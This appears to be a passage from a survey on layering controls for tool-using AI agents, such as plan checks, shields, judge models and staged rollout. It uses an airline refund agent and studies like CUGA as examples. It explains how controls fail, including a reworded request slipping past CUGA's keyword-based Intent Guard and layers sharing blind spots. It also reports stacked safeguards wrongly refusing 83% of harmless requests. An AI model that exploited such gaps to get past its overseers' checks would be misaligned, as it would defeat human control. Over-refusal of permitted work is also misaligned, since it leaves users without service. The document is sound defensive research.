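*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace an agent's evidence, describes a defence called Agent-Sentry, which checks whether untrusted sources have influenced a tool's sensitive arguments. Neither this check nor CaMeL's tracking of values would have caught the wrong date, because the date came from the airline's own database.

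To catch errors in trusted records, the airline needs a second source. It could compare each day's refunds with the bank's record of what customers paid. This would come too late to stop the first wrong refund, but it could keep the error from continuing for weeks. If the airline holds large refunds overnight, it can check them before the money goes out.

### What does a block leave behind?

A change can be unsafe halfway through even if it is correct once complete, as *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* points out for computer networks. In the airline case, a shield that judged each call separately allowed the agent to cancel the customer's flight and then refused the refund. She would have been well served if the agent had completed both steps, and would have lost little if it had done neither. She was harmed because it stopped between them.

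The airline can't rely on the model to recover if the shield blocks the refund after the cancellation, since the small models in the verifier-tax experiments seldom recovered after a block. It can instead require the plan to include a check that the refund is permitted before the cancellation step. If the shield still blocks the refund, the harness can automatically send the case to an employee.

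This solution needs enough employees, because if a faulty rule blocks a thousand refunds in a day, a thousand customers will be waiting. The airline should also test what happens after a block by forcing one at each step of a plan in a copy of the booking system, then inspecting the customer's booking and payments.

### Is the tested version the one that runs?

An operator may not know which model it is using. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of test cases, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 50 of them. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had answered each call.

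The rules in force may also differ from the rules staff have saved. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that keeps enforcing the last working rules if it fails to load new ones. This is safer than running without rules, but staff could easily believe the new ones are in force. The gateway therefore reports the saved version and the enforced version separately.

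If the airline records the model and rule versions with every call, it can stop the rollout when either differs from the tested version. An unexpected model matters most if it is the judge, because the judge's error rates may change.

Matching the conditions is harder because customers' requests change with the season. A canary runs under real conditions, but a small one will miss rare faults, as the 3/p calculation shows.

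### Do layers multiply?

An operator may accept that each control is imperfect but expect several together to let almost nothing through. Suppose a plan check, a shield and a session monitor each miss 10% of forbidden actions. If their misses are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from one shared gap, such as a rule that nobody wrote. The gap contains 5% of all forbidden actions, and every layer misses all of them. Each layer also misses 5 of the 95 percentage points outside the gap. If those other misses are independent, the combined share is

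0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ = 0.0501, or about 5%

That is 50 times as many misses, although each layer is exactly as accurate as before. Adding another layer helps only if it doesn't have the same gap:

| Layers, each missing 10% | Missed by all of them |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with the shared gap | 5.0% |
| Four layers with the shared gap | 5.0% |
| Three layers with the shared gap and one independent layer | 0.5% |

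The airline had this kind of gap when its plans, shield and test cases all treated a booking as having one payment date. Soteria's plan check and shield use the same specification, so neither enforces a rule that the specification omits.

Yang measured the overlap between real layers on 560 actions that a shield should block. The layers were the 174 pattern rules and several language models acting as judges:

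| Pair | Missed by each | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Two judges were equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, depending on the pair and the scoring. Choosing judges from different companies didn't clearly help. Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap came from actions that are hard for any judge and how much came from the judges working in similar ways.

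The result for rules and a judge is encouraging, but seven shared misses are too few to prove that their errors are independent. Yang claims only that the study detected no link between them. On a separate collection of risky commands from another team, the rules and judges overlapped much more. The study also didn't test an attacker who adapted to the layers, and a real attacker would look for the few actions that both miss.

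Improving one layer may not improve the system as a whole. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule layer's misses fell by 20%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Counting referrals differently also reversed five of the study's conclusions. For the airline, a referral counts as a catch only if an employee reads the case and stops the refund.

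False blocks add up differently, because one mistaken layer is enough to stop a permitted call. Three independent layers that each wrongly block 2% of permitted calls will together block 5.9%. Real combinations can be worse than such estimates. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards for single questions to a chatbot. Together they wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% estimated from measurements of each safeguard alone. They also let through more harmful requests than estimated, wherever the data were precise enough to tell.

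### CUGA's five checkpoints

CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM, combines several controls in one system. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | What it does | Can it stop an action? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent Guard | ends the run if the user's request is forbidden | yes |
| Playbook | adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt | no |
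| Tool Guide | adds advice to the tools' descriptions | no |
| Tool Approval | pauses the agent's code until a person approves it | yes |
| Output Formatter | changes the final answer | no, it acts after the tools have run |

In a demonstration, a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database, and the Intent Guard ends the run. The demonstration then assumes that a reworded request gets past the guard. The agent writes code to delete a database, and Tool Approval pauses the agent until a person decides whether to run the code.

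The Intent Guard and Tool Approval work well together because the Intent Guard compares the request with keywords and example phrases, while Tool Approval searches the agent's code for the names of sensitive tools. The Playbook, Tool Guide and Output Formatter can use the same kind of matching as the Intent Guard, so one unusual wording could get past four of the five checkpoints. Tool Approval also has an automatic setting, which removes the human check.

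Shlomov and colleagues tested CUGA on 27 insurance tasks and 26 business tasks:

| | Success without policies | Success with policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, insurance | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, insurance | 81% | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, business | 49.2% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, business | 50.0% | 68.5% |

The policies also made the models process more text. For Opus on the insurance tasks, the amount almost doubled, from 44,000 to 85,000 tokens.

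These gains show that CUGA's policies help an agent complete tasks, but they aren't evidence that blocking made it safer. In a separate experiment on the business tasks, success rose from 46.2% with no policies to 78.2% with five. All five were Playbooks or Tool Guides, which only give the model guidance. Some were also closely fitted to the test. For example, one contained instructions for calculating an average and fixed a single task. The researchers report no violation rate and didn't test a regression pack or a staged rollout.

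No study appears to have measured a plan check, a runtime shield and a staged release together on an agent that calls tools. Soteria's ablation included plan checks and a shield but no release controls, and OpenAI's account of its own release has no figures.

The closest experiment used a simulated robot arm. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, put new versions of the robot's skills through compatibility checks, isolated tests, shadow mode, monitoring and rollback. They deliberately included faulty versions and compared the full process with installing every new version immediately:

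| | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in the last round | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations in the last round | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The full process prevented every unsafe activation, but it kept only about a quarter of the improvement in completed tasks. That fraction is very uncertain because the differences in task success are small compared with the variation between runs. Shadow mode caught faults that the isolated tests had missed, and these made up 40% of all faults detected before activation. When a new version failed after activation, rollback restored a safe state in about 80% of attempts.

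Qin and colleagues also estimated what each stage contributed. Without shadow mode, the estimated rate of unsafe activations rose from zero to 6.2%. They calculated most of these estimates from logs of the full process, which can't show how the robot would have behaved if a stage had been missing. They reran only two of the reduced versions of the process, on a subset of the runs.
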